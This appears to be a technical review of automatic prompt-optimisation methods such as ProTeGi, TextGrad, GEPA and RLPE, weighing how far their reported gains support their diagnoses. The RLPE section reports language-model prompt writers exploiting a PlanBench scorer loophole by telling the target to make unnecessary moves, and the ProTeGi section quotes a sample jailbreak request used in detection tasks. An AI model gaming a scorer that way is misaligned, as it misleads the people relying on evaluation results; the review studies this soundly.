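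Chen and colleagues chose these measures by running 11,530 prompts ten times each and checking which of eight candidates best predicted success. The difficulty of the question, which doesn't depend on the prompt, had the most predictive weight, at 31 per cent. The prompt's clarity, coherence and specificity, as rated by a language model, together had only 18 per cent, so the researchers dropped all three. In this data, clarity predicted success much less well than question difficulty, although people reading a failed prompt tend to look for unclear wording.

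Companies also split scores for agents in daily use. Meituan, a Chinese local-services company, built *ATLAS* (2026) to evaluate Xiaotuan, an assistant that finds and recommends restaurants and shops. ATLAS checks the agent's reasoning, tool use and final response separately for problems such as irrelevance, factual errors and out-of-date information. In one example, the assistant recommended the wrong kind of food because it had misunderstood the request and replaced the food category when it rewrote the search query. Its response summarised the search results accurately, so a single score for the final answer would not have revealed the cause.

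Many of the checks rely on language models as judges. Meituan compared the judges' verdicts with about 1,000 labelled examples per check, and typically required an F1 score of 0.90 before using a judge. In a 14-day trial with nearly two million users per group, an agent that developers had improved with the help of ATLAS brought in 6.13 per cent more paid orders. This is good evidence that the checks are useful, but the trial tested all the improvements together, so it doesn't show that any particular diagnosis was right.

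### Looking for patterns in past edits

Optimisers log thousands of edits with their scores. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, searched such logs for kinds of edit that tend to help or harm. They recorded the change in accuracy between each pair of consecutive prompts. Their main analysis uses 2,095 pairs from DSPy running MIPROv2. They used another 17,708 pairs, from the reflective optimisers TextGrad and GEPA, as a rougher check.

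GPT-4o rated every prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, including clarity, the amount of redundant or irrelevant material, and metacognition, which is how much the prompt tells the model to monitor its own reasoning. Gong and Wen then compared edits that raised a feature's rating with edits that did not.

Directly comparing edits that add an instruction with edits that don't would be misleading, because optimisers don't edit at random. Suppose a log contains 100 edits to short prompts and 100 to long ones. Any edit raises a short prompt's score by 5 points and a long prompt's by 1. The optimiser adds a self-monitoring instruction in 80 of the edits to short prompts and 20 of the edits to long ones. Edits with the instruction raise scores by 4.2 points on average and the others by 1.8, so the instruction appears to be worth 2.4 points even though it has no effect.

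Propensity weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to edits that were unlikely given the state of the prompt. If $e$ is the estimated probability that an edit would add the instruction, an edit that added it gets a weight of $1/e$, and one that didn't gets $1/(1-e)$. The 80 short prompts with the instruction get a weight of 1.25 each and the 20 long ones get 5 each, so short and long prompts count equally. The same happens among the edits without the instruction. Both averages are then 3 points, so the false effect disappears.

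Gong and Wen estimated the probabilities from what they knew before each edit, including the prompt's length, its room for improvement, the target model and the dataset. They modified these weights slightly and capped them at 10 so that a few very unlikely edits could not dominate the estimates. The weighting changed the estimates by 0.018 on average.

They ran 60 tests, one for each feature in each of five groups of tasks. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, about three tests would appear significant by chance even if no feature mattered. Eleven were significant, and two remained so after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. Edits that added irrelevant material were associated with a change in accuracy 6.0 percentage points worse than that of other edits, and edits that added self-monitoring with a change 6.2 points better. Both results are for the sequential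 reasoning group, whose only task in this data is joining the last letters of several words.

The result for self-monitoring is the more convincing of the two. When Gong and Wen replaced GPT-4o's ratings with a measure of how often words about reasoning appeared in the prompt, they found a similar association of 0.064 on the same task, and the TextGrad and GEPA edits showed an association in the same direction. For irrelevant material, they used word count as a proxy and found that edits that added words were associated with results 0.097 better, the opposite of what the ratings suggested. Longer prompts aren't necessarily less relevant, so this neither refutes nor supports the finding.

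In a separate set of 15 tests, two associations with particular phrases also survived correction. Adding phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" was associated with results 0.103 worse on maths, and adding phrases such as "briefly" or "avoid" with results 0.083 worse on logic. The effect on maths came mostly from one dataset, MultiArith. Accuracy on the maths tasks started at about 97 per cent, so edits could lower it much more than they could raise it. Across all the tasks, though, Gong and Wen found only a weak link between room for improvement and gains.

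Gong and Wen call all of these results associations, not causes. Propensity weighting can correct only for recorded variables, and they had no full record of each optimiser's search. An optimiser may add "make sure to" after repeated failures, in which case the phrase is a sign that the search was already going badly. Optimisers also combine edits. In 24 per cent of the pairs, the optimiser inserted phrases like "make sure to" together with phrases about step-by-step reasoning.

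A small experiment shows that an intervention can give a very different result from an association in the logs. In the logs, adding phrases about step-by-step reasoning was associated with maths results that were 0.048 worse, although this was not significant after correction. Gong and Wen then added a clear step-by-step instruction to a prompt for Qwen2-VL-7B, and its accuracy on 25 GSM8K problems rose from 28 to 60 per cent. They suggest that the phrases in the logs were vaguer than their instruction. Their instruction also told the model how to mark its final answer, so the experiment changed two things at once.

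### Comparing whole runs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, compared complete optimisation runs to find out when optimising is worthwhile. They applied six methods to four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku as the target model. The methods included APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, but not GEPA or TextGrad. Of the 72 final prompts, 49 per cent scored below the unoptimised prompt. With Amazon's Nova Lite as the target model, 14 of the 24 combinations of method and task scored below the unoptimised prompt.

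They also tested whether prompts interact in two-agent systems where each agent has its own prompt. They wrote ten prompts for each agent, ran all 100 pairs on the same questions, and subtracted each question's average score so that differences in difficulty would not obscure the effects of the prompts. An analysis of variance then divided the remaining variation into the effect of each agent's prompt and the interaction between them.

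The interaction between the two agents' prompts was never significant. In one case it accounted for about 2 per cent of the total variance, more than the 0.6 per cent for the first agent's prompt. But in a ten-by-ten grid, the interaction has 81 degrees of freedom, or independent ways for random variation to look like an interaction, while each agent's prompt has only nine. Per degree of freedom, the interaction accounted for 0.025 per cent of the variance and the first agent's prompt for 0.067 per cent. These results suggest that developers can often optimise the two agents separately, but they don't show whether sections within a single prompt interact, as the instructions in *PRISM* did.

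On one of the four tasks, all six methods beat the unoptimised prompt, by up to 6.8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps when a task rewards an output format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default. This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier cases in which format accounted for much of the gain, but it is based on one successful task out of four. Zhang and colleagues propose a ten-minute test for this kind of room for improvement before a full run. A missing format is also easy to spot, so someone could have suggested the same explanation after reading a few of the model's replies, without running an optimiser.

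## How failed runs are turned into diagnoses and prompt edits

Reading a few failed runs can show why a prompt fails when the scores can't. Agrawal and colleagues ran their optimiser, GEPA, in reverse to find prompts that made GPT-5 Mini worse at maths while still describing the task correctly. One such prompt scattered trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins among the instructions, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, fell from 76 to 10 per cent. Most of the replies ended with a placeholder copied from the formatting instruction, the words "final answer" in angle brackets, where the number should have been. The scores alone could not distinguish this failure from errors made because the trivia distracted the model from the maths.

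The replies show where those runs went wrong, but not why facts about honey would make a model copy out a placeholder. Agrawal and colleagues could only suggest that these facts interact with the strict formatting rule.

One reason to give an optimiser text is that it helps locate errors. Many systems call a language model several times, and a single score for the final answer doesn't show which call failed. A trace records every step, so a reflector can look for the one that went wrong. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (2024) applies the same idea to whole programs, including their console output. *Text2Grad*, which uses written criticism to train a model's weights, likewise argues that single-number rewards hide why a model succeeds or fails.

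Text may also let the optimiser draw a general rule from one failure. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system that Agrawal and colleagues optimised searches once, summarises what it finds, and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that second query only named the inputs and the output. GEPA rewrote it to include the point that the first search often covers only one of the things the question involves. If the summary gives the population of a small civil parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The optimiser could not have inferred this rule from a score of 0 for the same run. The example presumably came from a training question, but the rule could help with any question that has the same structure.

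A single failure fits many rules, though. The failure on the Madeira question would also fit "always include a year in the query". Which rule the reflector chooses depends on its prior knowledge of how such tasks go wrong. Agrawal and colleagues count this knowledge as an advantage of working in text, but it also means that a sensible rule may draw little on the run itself.

### ProTeGi turns guesses into edits

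Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced ProTeGi, an early reflective optimiser. For each prompt it is working on, a round goes as follows:

1. The program runs the prompt on 64 training examples and collects the errors in groups of four.
2. It shows a language model the prompt and a group of errors, and asks for four reasons why the prompt "could have gotten these examples wrong".
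3. The language model edits the prompt once for each reason. It sees the errors again, followed by the words "the problem with this prompt is that" and the reason.
4. The language model writes two paraphrases of each edited prompt.
5. The program takes eight of the new prompts at random and tests them. The best four prompts overall go on to the next round. Keeping several candidates like this is called beam search.

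The program requests four possible reasons in step 2, then presents each one as the actual problem in step 3 without checking which is right. It therefore relies on the scores in step 5 to eliminate the bad guesses.

Testing every prompt on every example would be expensive, so ProTeGi spends more tests on the promising ones. At each step $t$ it tests the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}},$$

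where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's estimated score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of tests it has had, and $c$ controls how much the program favours prompts that it has rarely tested. With a budget of 25 tests per prompt, this rule gave an F1 of 0.83 on one task, against 0.77 when every prompt got an equal share. That gain came entirely from using scores better.

The four yes-or-no tasks were detecting hate speech, lies, Arabic sarcasm and jailbreaks (attempts to get an AI system to break its rules). The target model answered in one word, so the language model diagnosing its errors had no reasoning to read and worked from the inputs, the wrong answers and the correct ones.

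Some of its diagnoses were reasonable. When the target model misjudged a senator's statement about small businesses, the diagnosis was that the prompt left out the speaker's possible biases, and the new prompt mentioned them. Other diagnoses were unreasonable. In one case, the target model failed to recognise a jailbreak in a user message that asked for a list of common child grooming techniques "for my school project". The diagnosis was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the edited prompt asked whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task.

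In a third case, the target model wrongly labelled a comment as hate speech. The diagnosis was that the prompt was written as if hate speech were always explicit, whereas this comment was sarcastic and indirect. The question in the new prompt was whether the text targeted people because of their religion, gender or other characteristics, with no mention of sarcasm or indirect language. Pryzant and colleagues concluded that the language model had ignored the diagnosis and redefined hate speech from its own knowledge.

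Pryzant and colleagues compared ProTeGi with a search that tried the same number of candidate prompts but generated them only by paraphrasing. Over 12 runs of each, ProTeGi's accuracy was five points higher on the jailbreak task and one or two points higher on the other tasks. The written criticism may explain the difference, but the model that wrote the edits also saw the misclassified examples and their correct labels, which the paraphraser did not. Performance on all four tasks peaked after about three rounds, which they attributed to overfitting or to the search getting stuck.

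### TextGrad passes criticism backwards

ProTeGi criticises the prompt directly, while *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) criticises the output first and works back to the prompt. *Nature* published a version of *TextGrad* in 2025 as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*.

The idea comes from how developers train neural networks. If a loss $L$ (a measure of error) depends on an output $y$, and $y$ depends on a weight $x$, the chain rule of calculus gives the effect of the weight on the loss:

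$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}.$$

Training software applies this rule backwards through the network, layer by layer, and then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. TextGrad imitates this procedure with written comments. Suppose the target model has to count the fruit in a list of two bananas, three apples and a trombone, and it answers six. An evaluation marks the answer as wrong. TextGrad then takes three steps.

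First, a language model criticises the answer in light of the evaluation. It might write that a trombone is not a fruit. In TextGrad's notation,

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prediction}} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}(\text{Prediction},\ \text{Evaluation}).$$

Next, the language model reads the prompt, the answer and this criticism, and explains how to improve the prompt. It might recommend telling the target model to check that each item belongs to the right category:

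$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prompt}} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\left(\text{Prompt},\ \text{Prediction},\ \frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prediction}}\right).$$

Finally, the language model rewrites the prompt to take account of the advice. TextGrad calls this textual gradient descent, or TGD:

$$\text{Prompt}_{\text{new}} = \text{TGD.step}\left(\text{Prompt},\ \frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prompt}}\right).$$

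The fractions here stand for pieces of text, and $\nabla_{\text{LLM}}$ stands for a request to a language model. In a system with several steps, TextGrad repeats the second request for each earlier step. If one prompt affects several later outputs, it collects the criticism from all of them. For a batch of examples, TextGrad joins the comments end to end, whereas ordinary training adds up the gradients.

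Yuksekgonul and colleagues call gradients a metaphor, and I think the metaphor is weakest at $\partial y/\partial x$. In calculus, that term is the amount by which the output would change if the weight changed slightly, and training software computes it exactly. TextGrad has no such quantity. The language model sees one prompt and the answer that followed it, and guesses how a different prompt would have changed the answer. This is the causal claim that a diagnosis makes, and the chain-rule notation makes it look like the result of a calculation. (Melcer and colleagues tested other parts of the analogy.)

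The evaluation can contain very little information. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes a version of the method in which it can be a sentence saying that the prediction does not match. The rest of the criticism then has to come from the reflector.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used TextGrad to improve prompts for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o as the reflector. Each of the 12 rounds used three training examples, and the program kept an edit only if it improved the score on a validation set. Accuracy rose from 77.8 to 91.9 per cent on a counting task and from 72.9 to 81.1 per cent on GSM8K. On GSM8K and a word-sorting task, TextGrad only matched a DSPy optimiser that adds worked examples to the prompt and writes no criticism.

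The final prompt for counting tells the model to list each item with its quantity, check that each item is relevant and add up the numbers, which looks like a response to particular mistakes. The final GSM8K prompt tells the model to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps and check the calculations, which someone could have written without ever seeing a failed run. According to Zhao and colleagues, TextGrad's prompts can have the opposite problem, because after several rounds they focus on individual cases and overfit the training set.

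### Marking the words before changing them

ProTeGi and TextGrad can rewrite the whole prompt at every step, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the score. *Local Prompt Optimization* (Jain and Chowdhary, 2025) adds a step before the rewrite, in which the language model puts tags around the parts of the prompt that need editing. It can tag several places, each at most five words long. It then rewrites the prompt, concentrating on the tagged words.

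Jain and Chowdhary say the marked words caused the wrong answers. This diagnosis is more specific than a general complaint about the prompt, and an ablation could test it, but the method rewrites the prompt without running one. In their example, the starting prompt is "Let's think step by step" and the language model marks "think" and "step by step", which is everything except the first word. It is hard to see how the word "think" could have caused any arithmetic errors. The final prompt tells the target model to read the problem carefully, think through each step and verify each calculation.

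The extra step did improve scores when Jain and Chowdhary added it to three existing methods, including ProTeGi, with GPT-3.5 as the target and GPT-4o as the optimiser. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on average on two sets of maths problems and by 2.3 on 27 reasoning tasks. ProTeGi found its best maths prompt after two rounds instead of four, but APE took longer with the step than without it. Jain and Chowdhary suggest that the language model benefits from having fewer words to change and from reasoning before it edits. Either could help even if the model marked the wrong words.

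Local editing is probably most useful for long prompts. Jain and Chowdhary, who work at Microsoft, also tried it on an internal prompt of about 8,000 tokens for choosing tools to handle user requests, and performance improved by 6 per cent. They say that editing only one tool's instructions ensures that performance on the other tools doesn't get worse. It does make damage less likely, but instructions in one part of a prompt can affect how the model follows those in another, so the other tools still need testing.

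### GEPA's loop

GEPA combines reflection with an evolutionary search. Besides training and validation examples, it needs a feedback function, which returns a score and a written comment for each run. Many of these comments, which GEPA's project page calls the textual analogue of a gradient, come from ordinary code. For HotpotQA, the function lists the relevant documents the system has not yet found. For a task about following precise instructions, it lists which requirements the reply met and which it didn't. If people have graded the replies, the function can pass on their explanations.

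The pool of prompts starts with just the user's own. GEPA then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of runs:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool. If the system has several steps with separate prompts, it takes them in turn and edits one at a time.
2. It runs the system on three random training examples and records the traces, scores and comments.
3. The reflector reads all this with the current prompt and writes a new one.
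4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three examples. If the score has not improved, it discards the edit. This is the acceptance test.
5. If the score has improved, GEPA runs the new prompt on every validation example, records each score and adds the prompt to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Agrawal and colleagues describe step 3 as attributing successes and failures to elements of the prompt. The reflector's instructions, however, are to work out a detailed description of the task and to include all the niche factual information it can find in the runs and feedback, along with any general strategy the target model seems to have used. They do not require it to state why any run failed. A diagnosis may appear in the reflector's reasoning, but GEPA needs only the new prompt. Its edits are therefore as much notes on the task as responses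 to errors.

Three examples are a weak test for accepting an edit. If the target model has an even chance of getting each one right whatever the prompt says, a useless edit will beat the old prompt about 34 per cent of the time. The validation scores are a better guide to whether the edit helped, and they determine which prompts GEPA edits next.

GEPA chooses which prompt to edit by comparing scores on individual validation examples, so it doesn't always edit the prompt with the best average. For each example, it finds the highest score any prompt has achieved and records which prompts achieved it. It drops any prompt that another dominates, meaning the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Like EvoPrompt, it then picks one of the remaining prompts at random, but each prompt's probability is proportional to the number of examples on which it is best or tied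 for best.

The two prompts for 100 physics problems, one with guidance on units and one with an answer format, each got 70 right but failed on different problems. A third prompt might get 75 right by solving the 40 that both others solve, 20 that only the first solves and 15 that only the second solves. A search that always edited the highest-scoring prompt would choose the third every time. GEPA would choose each of the three about a third of the time, because no prompt solves every problem that another solves. It would exclude a fourth prompt that solved only the shared 40.

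A variant called GEPA+Merge also combines prompts. If two descendants of the same system have improved different steps, it can take the better version of each step.

### One edit to a privacy prompt

In PUPA, a set of privacy tasks, a trusted model removes the private details from a user's request and sends the rest to a more powerful external model. The score combines the quality of the final response with the amount of personal information leaked. The feedback gives these two components separately. According to DSPy's *Reflective Prompt Evolution with GEPA*, this helps the reflector identify what needs improvement.

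The starting prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini was two sentences long. It told the model to write a request for help from an external model without revealing private information about the user. This prompt scored 82.26 on the validation examples.

GEPA ran it on three training requests and passed the results to the reflector, which wrote a prompt of several hundred words. The new prompt tells the model to:

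- replace names, dates, locations and web addresses with general terms
- work out whether the user wants a translation, event recommendations, advice, a summary or something else
- keep enough of the request for the external model to give a useful answer
- write a paragraph explaining how the new request protects the user's privacy, followed by the request itself.

The new prompt passed the acceptance test and scored 90.99 on the validation examples, a gain of 8.73 points from a single edit.

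The old prompt didn't say what counted as private, which may be why the model leaked details. The new prompt explained what to remove, but it also told the model to identify the task and write out its reasoning. Either of those last two instructions could have raised the score by itself, so the higher score doesn't confirm the diagnosis. The score's two components would show whether leaks fell or responses improved, but not which instruction was responsible.

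Two further edits raised the score to 94.44 and then 94.67. The prompts also became more specific. One prompt gives "an interdisciplinary health minor" as a replacement for a university's course code. A later version includes a person's name, apparently from a training request, as an example of what to remove. The name would go only to the trusted model, but it shows how closely the reflector can copy from the runs it reads.

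### What GEPA's results compare

The version of the paper presented at the 2026 ICLR conference compares GEPA with MIPROv2 and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to favour those that score above the group's average. These are the test scores with Qwen3 8B as the target model:

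| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 |
| PUPA (protecting privacy) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 |
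| LiveBench-Math (mixed maths) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 |

GEPA beat GRPO by about 6 points on average and by 19 on HotpotQA. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, and the two scored nearly the same on the other maths task. Most of the GRPO experiments trained a small set of added weights, but GEPA's lead was similar when GRPO retrained the whole model on a version of HoVer.

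Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs, while GRPO used 24,000. GEPA gained only 1.7 points on that task, and GRPO finished below the starting prompt. GEPA's full budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 runs, between 3 and 13 times fewer than GRPO's. Most of GEPA's runs were on validation examples, where it receives only the scores.

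GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 53.03 across the same six tasks with the starting prompts, 58.67 with MIPROv2 and 65.22 with GEPA. GEPA's average lead over MIPROv2 was about 7 points with either model. The lead of more than 10 points reported in the paper's abstract can only apply to particular tasks, such as AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B, where MIPROv2 lowered the score.

These experiments are good evidence that GEPA is an effective optimiser, but they compare whole systems. GRPO changes the model's weights instead of its prompts. MIPROv2 chooses from a fixed set of instructions and demonstrations, while GEPA keeps writing new instructions, reads feedback and maintains a varied pool of prompts. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

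TextGrad is a closer comparison to GEPA because it also uses text feedback. Agrawal and colleagues gave it the same scores and feedback as GEPA, except for the comments on individual steps, and it averaged 59.14 with GPT-4.1 Mini. That is barely above MIPROv2 and 6 points below GEPA, so using text feedback was not enough to produce GEPA's results.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested how much depends on the pool by changing only how GEPA picks the next prompt to edit. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, the normal method raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always editing the best prompt raised it by 6.1, and a beam search like ProTeGi's raised it by 5.1. About half of GEPA's gain therefore depended on how it used scores to choose prompts. Measuring how much the text contributes requires experiments that change only what the reflector reads.

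Agrawal and colleagues found that the prompts GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B also worked well on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score by 9.0 points. Prompts developed for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12.2. If the edits had mainly corrected weaknesses peculiar to Qwen3 8B, they should have helped GPT-4.1 Mini much less. The two models may share some weaknesses, but I suspect most of the benefit came from better descriptions of the task, which any model can use.

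### Training the prompt writer on scores

In all of these methods, the reflector is an ordinary language model. Scores determine which of its edits are kept, but they don't change how it reads the next trace. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) instead uses scores to train the reflector.

RLPE (Reinforcement Learned Prompt Engineering) uses Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, as its reflector, which Singhal and colleagues call an advisor. The advisor sees ten traces from the target model, gpt-oss-20b, including the internal reasoning, the final answer, the verdict and the correct answer. Its instructions are to diagnose what is reducing accuracy and then write one prompt for the whole benchmark. The target model answers the same ten questions again with that prompt, and the reward is the share it answers correctly. The advisor writes eight prompts for each set of traces, and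 GRPO adjusts the advisor's weights to favour the prompts with higher rewards. Training covers 12,800 prompts in total.

The trained advisor wrote better prompts than much larger models on two of the three benchmarks. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, its prompts gave the target model an average accuracy of 51.6 per cent, compared with 44.8 for prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4 for those by Claude Opus 5, another leading model from mid-2026. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the figures were 27.5, 23.0 and 22.2 respectively. GEPA and TextGrad, with GPT-5.6 Sol as their reflector, also did worse than RLPE on both benchmarks, but they did better on PlanBench, a test of planning how to rearrange blocks, and on JustLogic, a logic benchmark that Singhal and colleagues kept out of training. On JustLogic, prompts from the three trained advisors scored between 53.0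 and 54.4 per cent, compared with 50.0 for the same model without training and 65.5 for GEPA.

Because the trained advisor and the untrained model read the same traces, comparing them shows the effect of training but not how much the traces contributed.

Training on scores doesn't require the advisor to write a diagnosis. The program ignores anything outside the prompt tags, so a diagnosis affects the reward only through the prompt that follows it. Training will tend to encourage accurate diagnoses if they lead to better prompts, but it will also reinforce false ones that regularly come before good prompts. The advisor could also learn that certain instructions usually work and largely ignore the traces. The accuracy its prompts achieve would not show which of these had happened.

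One prompt from the training on BIG-Bench Extra Hard tells the target model not to write "I guess", "probably" or "it's too complex", and to trace every step, check its answer and not lower its effort. These instructions could reflect a precise diagnosis, because Singhal and colleagues ran the target model at its lowest reasoning setting, where it might well give up early. The instructions could also be a general formula for making this model work harder. Such a formula would have earned high rewards, because Singhal and colleagues had deliberately chosen benchmarks on which more reasoning improves accuracy.

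Results on other target models partly test whether the advisor diagnoses each model from its traces. For each new model, the advisor read fresh traces of that model attempting Enigmata puzzles and wrote ten prompts. Accuracy rose by 12.3 points on average for gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the one used in training. It rose by only 1.2 for GPT-5 nano, and fell by 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and 3.4 for Gemma 4 26B. An advisor that diagnosed each model from its traces should have adapted better, unless those models had few failures that a prompt could fix. It seems more likely that the advisor had learned what works on one family of models.

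Even without this training, a prompt writer can find instructions that suit the scorer better than the task. The original PlanBench instructions didn't make clear whether a plan could be longer than necessary, and the scorer accepted any valid plan. Many prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 told the target model to put every block on the table and rebuild the stacks, and one explained that "extra moves cost nothing". When Singhal and colleagues switched to a version that accepts only the shortest plans, accuracy fell by 23.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts and 20.3 with Claude Opus 5's, compared with 15.9 for RLPE's. The trained advisor never found the loophole, and many of its prompts already asked for short plans.

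## What the reflector is shown and how much it helps

GEPA differs from competing optimisers in several ways, so its results can't show how much the reflector gains from reading traces. A few experiments from 2026 keep the optimiser the same and change only the evidence the reflector gets.

### Scores, summaries and traces

The largest reported effects come from optimising a harness, the code and instructions around a language model. The harness controls what the model reads at each step, which tools it can use and what happens to its output, so the prompt is only one part of it.

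In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent, Claude Code, rewrite a harness for three classification tasks, such as predicting criminal charges from case descriptions. In every version of the experiment, the agent could open files containing the code and scores from all its earlier attempts. One version also included summaries by a language model, and another included the full traces.

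| What the agent could read besides the code | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Each median covers the harnesses the agent tried in a search, which numbered 40 for the full system. Lee and colleagues also had the same model write harnesses without building on earlier ones, and the best of these scored 44.2. Searching with scores alone was therefore no better than not searching. The agent needed the traces to make progress, and the summaries were no substitute because a summariser has to decide which details to keep before anyone knows which will matter.

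All these accuracies were measured on the examples that guided the search, and each condition seems to have had only one search. But a 15-point gap in the median is hard to explain by one harness scoring well by chance.

In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) report nearly the same pattern for a harness optimiser that also aims for safety and low cost. On synthetic classification questions, the best accuracy during the search was 41.0 per cent with scores only, 34.9 per cent with scores and summaries, and 57.0 per cent with full traces. They don't say how many searches each figure is based on.

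The search used 50 questions, each marked right or wrong, so the score from a single pass would be a multiple of 2 per cent, but none of the three figures is. Two of them are within 0.3 points of the best scores in *Meta-Harness*, and the third equals its median score with summaries, although the questions and the target model were different. Unless this match can be explained, the table shouldn't count as a second, independent result.

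Another comparison by Mukherjee and Tanjim found almost no benefit from traces. They replaced the traces with a single number for each harness that combined accuracy, safety and cost. They then tested the final harnesses on 17 sets of tasks with up to 12 target models. Average accuracy was 64.1 per cent with traces and 63.9 per cent without them. On the synthetic classification questions, the gap was 2 points instead of 16. Traces helped on ten of the 17 sets, by up to 8.8 points, and hurt on the other seven, by up to 10.6 points.

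This second comparison deserves more weight because it covers far more tasks and uses held-out examples. It may still understate the value of traces, because the agent also had files of advice for each kind of task, including common mistakes and strategies to try. Mukherjee and Tanjim say these files saved the agent from rediscovering this advice from traces.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EMHO*, tested traces together with another kind of evidence, the history of earlier changes to the harness and their scores. Their agent controls a simulated robot, with Qwen3.8 27B as both the target model and the optimiser. On a basic navigation task, the robot reached its target in 60.0 per cent of episodes with the starting harness. After ten rounds of optimisation, the success rates were:

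| | Without the history | With the history |
|---|---|---|
| Without traces | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| With traces | 66.7 | 76.7 |

Reading across the rows, these percentages fit 19, 21, 20 and 23 successes in 30 episodes. Traces alone therefore added one success, and the history alone added two. The paper reports no repeat searches, and the optimiser used these same episodes to choose between harnesses. If the best and worst of the four harnesses had different outcomes on ten episodes, Hu and Tang's formula would give the 13-point gap between them a standard error of about 10 points, not including random variation between searches. The ranking is plausible, but another set of searches could easily produce a different one.

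The robot often tried to move in a blocked direction, then tried the same direction again. The optimiser responded by adding code that records the blocked move and warns the model against repeating it. Traces could help here because a success rate of 60 per cent would not suggest that change.

The history can also help by showing which of two combined changes may have caused a drop in performance. In one *Meta-Harness* search, the agent's first two harnesses each combined a code fix with the same prompt rewrite, and both did worse than the original. The agent suspected the rewrite and tried the fixes without it. A trace from either harness alone could not have separated the effects of the two changes so clearly.

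Results for harnesses may not carry over to prompts. A harness can fail because of a bug, a badly timed tool call or lost information, and traces show these faults directly. When a prompt controls a single reply, the question, the reply and the right answer may already contain most of the useful evidence.

### Nine strategies for one reflector

Zhou and Cheng ran the broadest test on prompts alone. They used a search based on GEPA's, with Qwen3.5 9B as both the target model and the reflector. In each of 20 rounds, the program takes a prompt from its pool and runs it on 20 training questions. It then forms five groups of three questions, and the reflector writes one new prompt for each group.

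Normally, the program runs each new prompt on its own three questions. Only the prompt with the best score goes on to the validation set, and only if it beats the old prompt on the same questions.

Zhou and Cheng compared nine strategies on five datasets. Three of the datasets, LiveBench-Math, HotpotQA and IFBench, were also used in GEPA's tests. The other two are OlympiadBench (competition maths) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The table shows the gain in test accuracy over the starting prompt, in percentage points. The last column is the average gain without LiveBench-Math.

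| Strategy | All five | LiveBench-Math | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only failures | 8.0 | 33.7 | 1.5 |
| Show a balanced mix of failures and successes | 7.5 | 28.2 | 2.3 |
| Alternate between showing nothing and showing a natural mix | 5.2 | 12.6 | 3.3 |
| Show a natural mix and ask for facts about the subject | 4.6 | 12.9 | 2.6 |
| Show nothing, but test the new prompts on three questions | 4.5 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
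| Show a natural mix and forbid facts about the subject | 3.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| Show a natural mix | 3.6 | 13.3 | 1.2 |
| Show a natural mix and let a language model pick the best prompt | 2.2 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Show nothing and skip the three-question test | 1.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

Showing the reflector only failures did best on average, but almost entirely because of LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0 to 67.7 per cent. On the other four datasets this strategy gained 1.5 points, and five of the other strategies gained more.

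The gain on LiveBench-Math is large enough to take seriously, but its cause is unclear. Zhou and Cheng suggest that the failures led to better general procedures for reasoning, but they say their data can't establish this. The questions require exact answer formats, and the scorer counted replies over 4,096 tokens as failures. A prompt that corrected the format or shortened the replies could therefore have raised the score without improving the maths.

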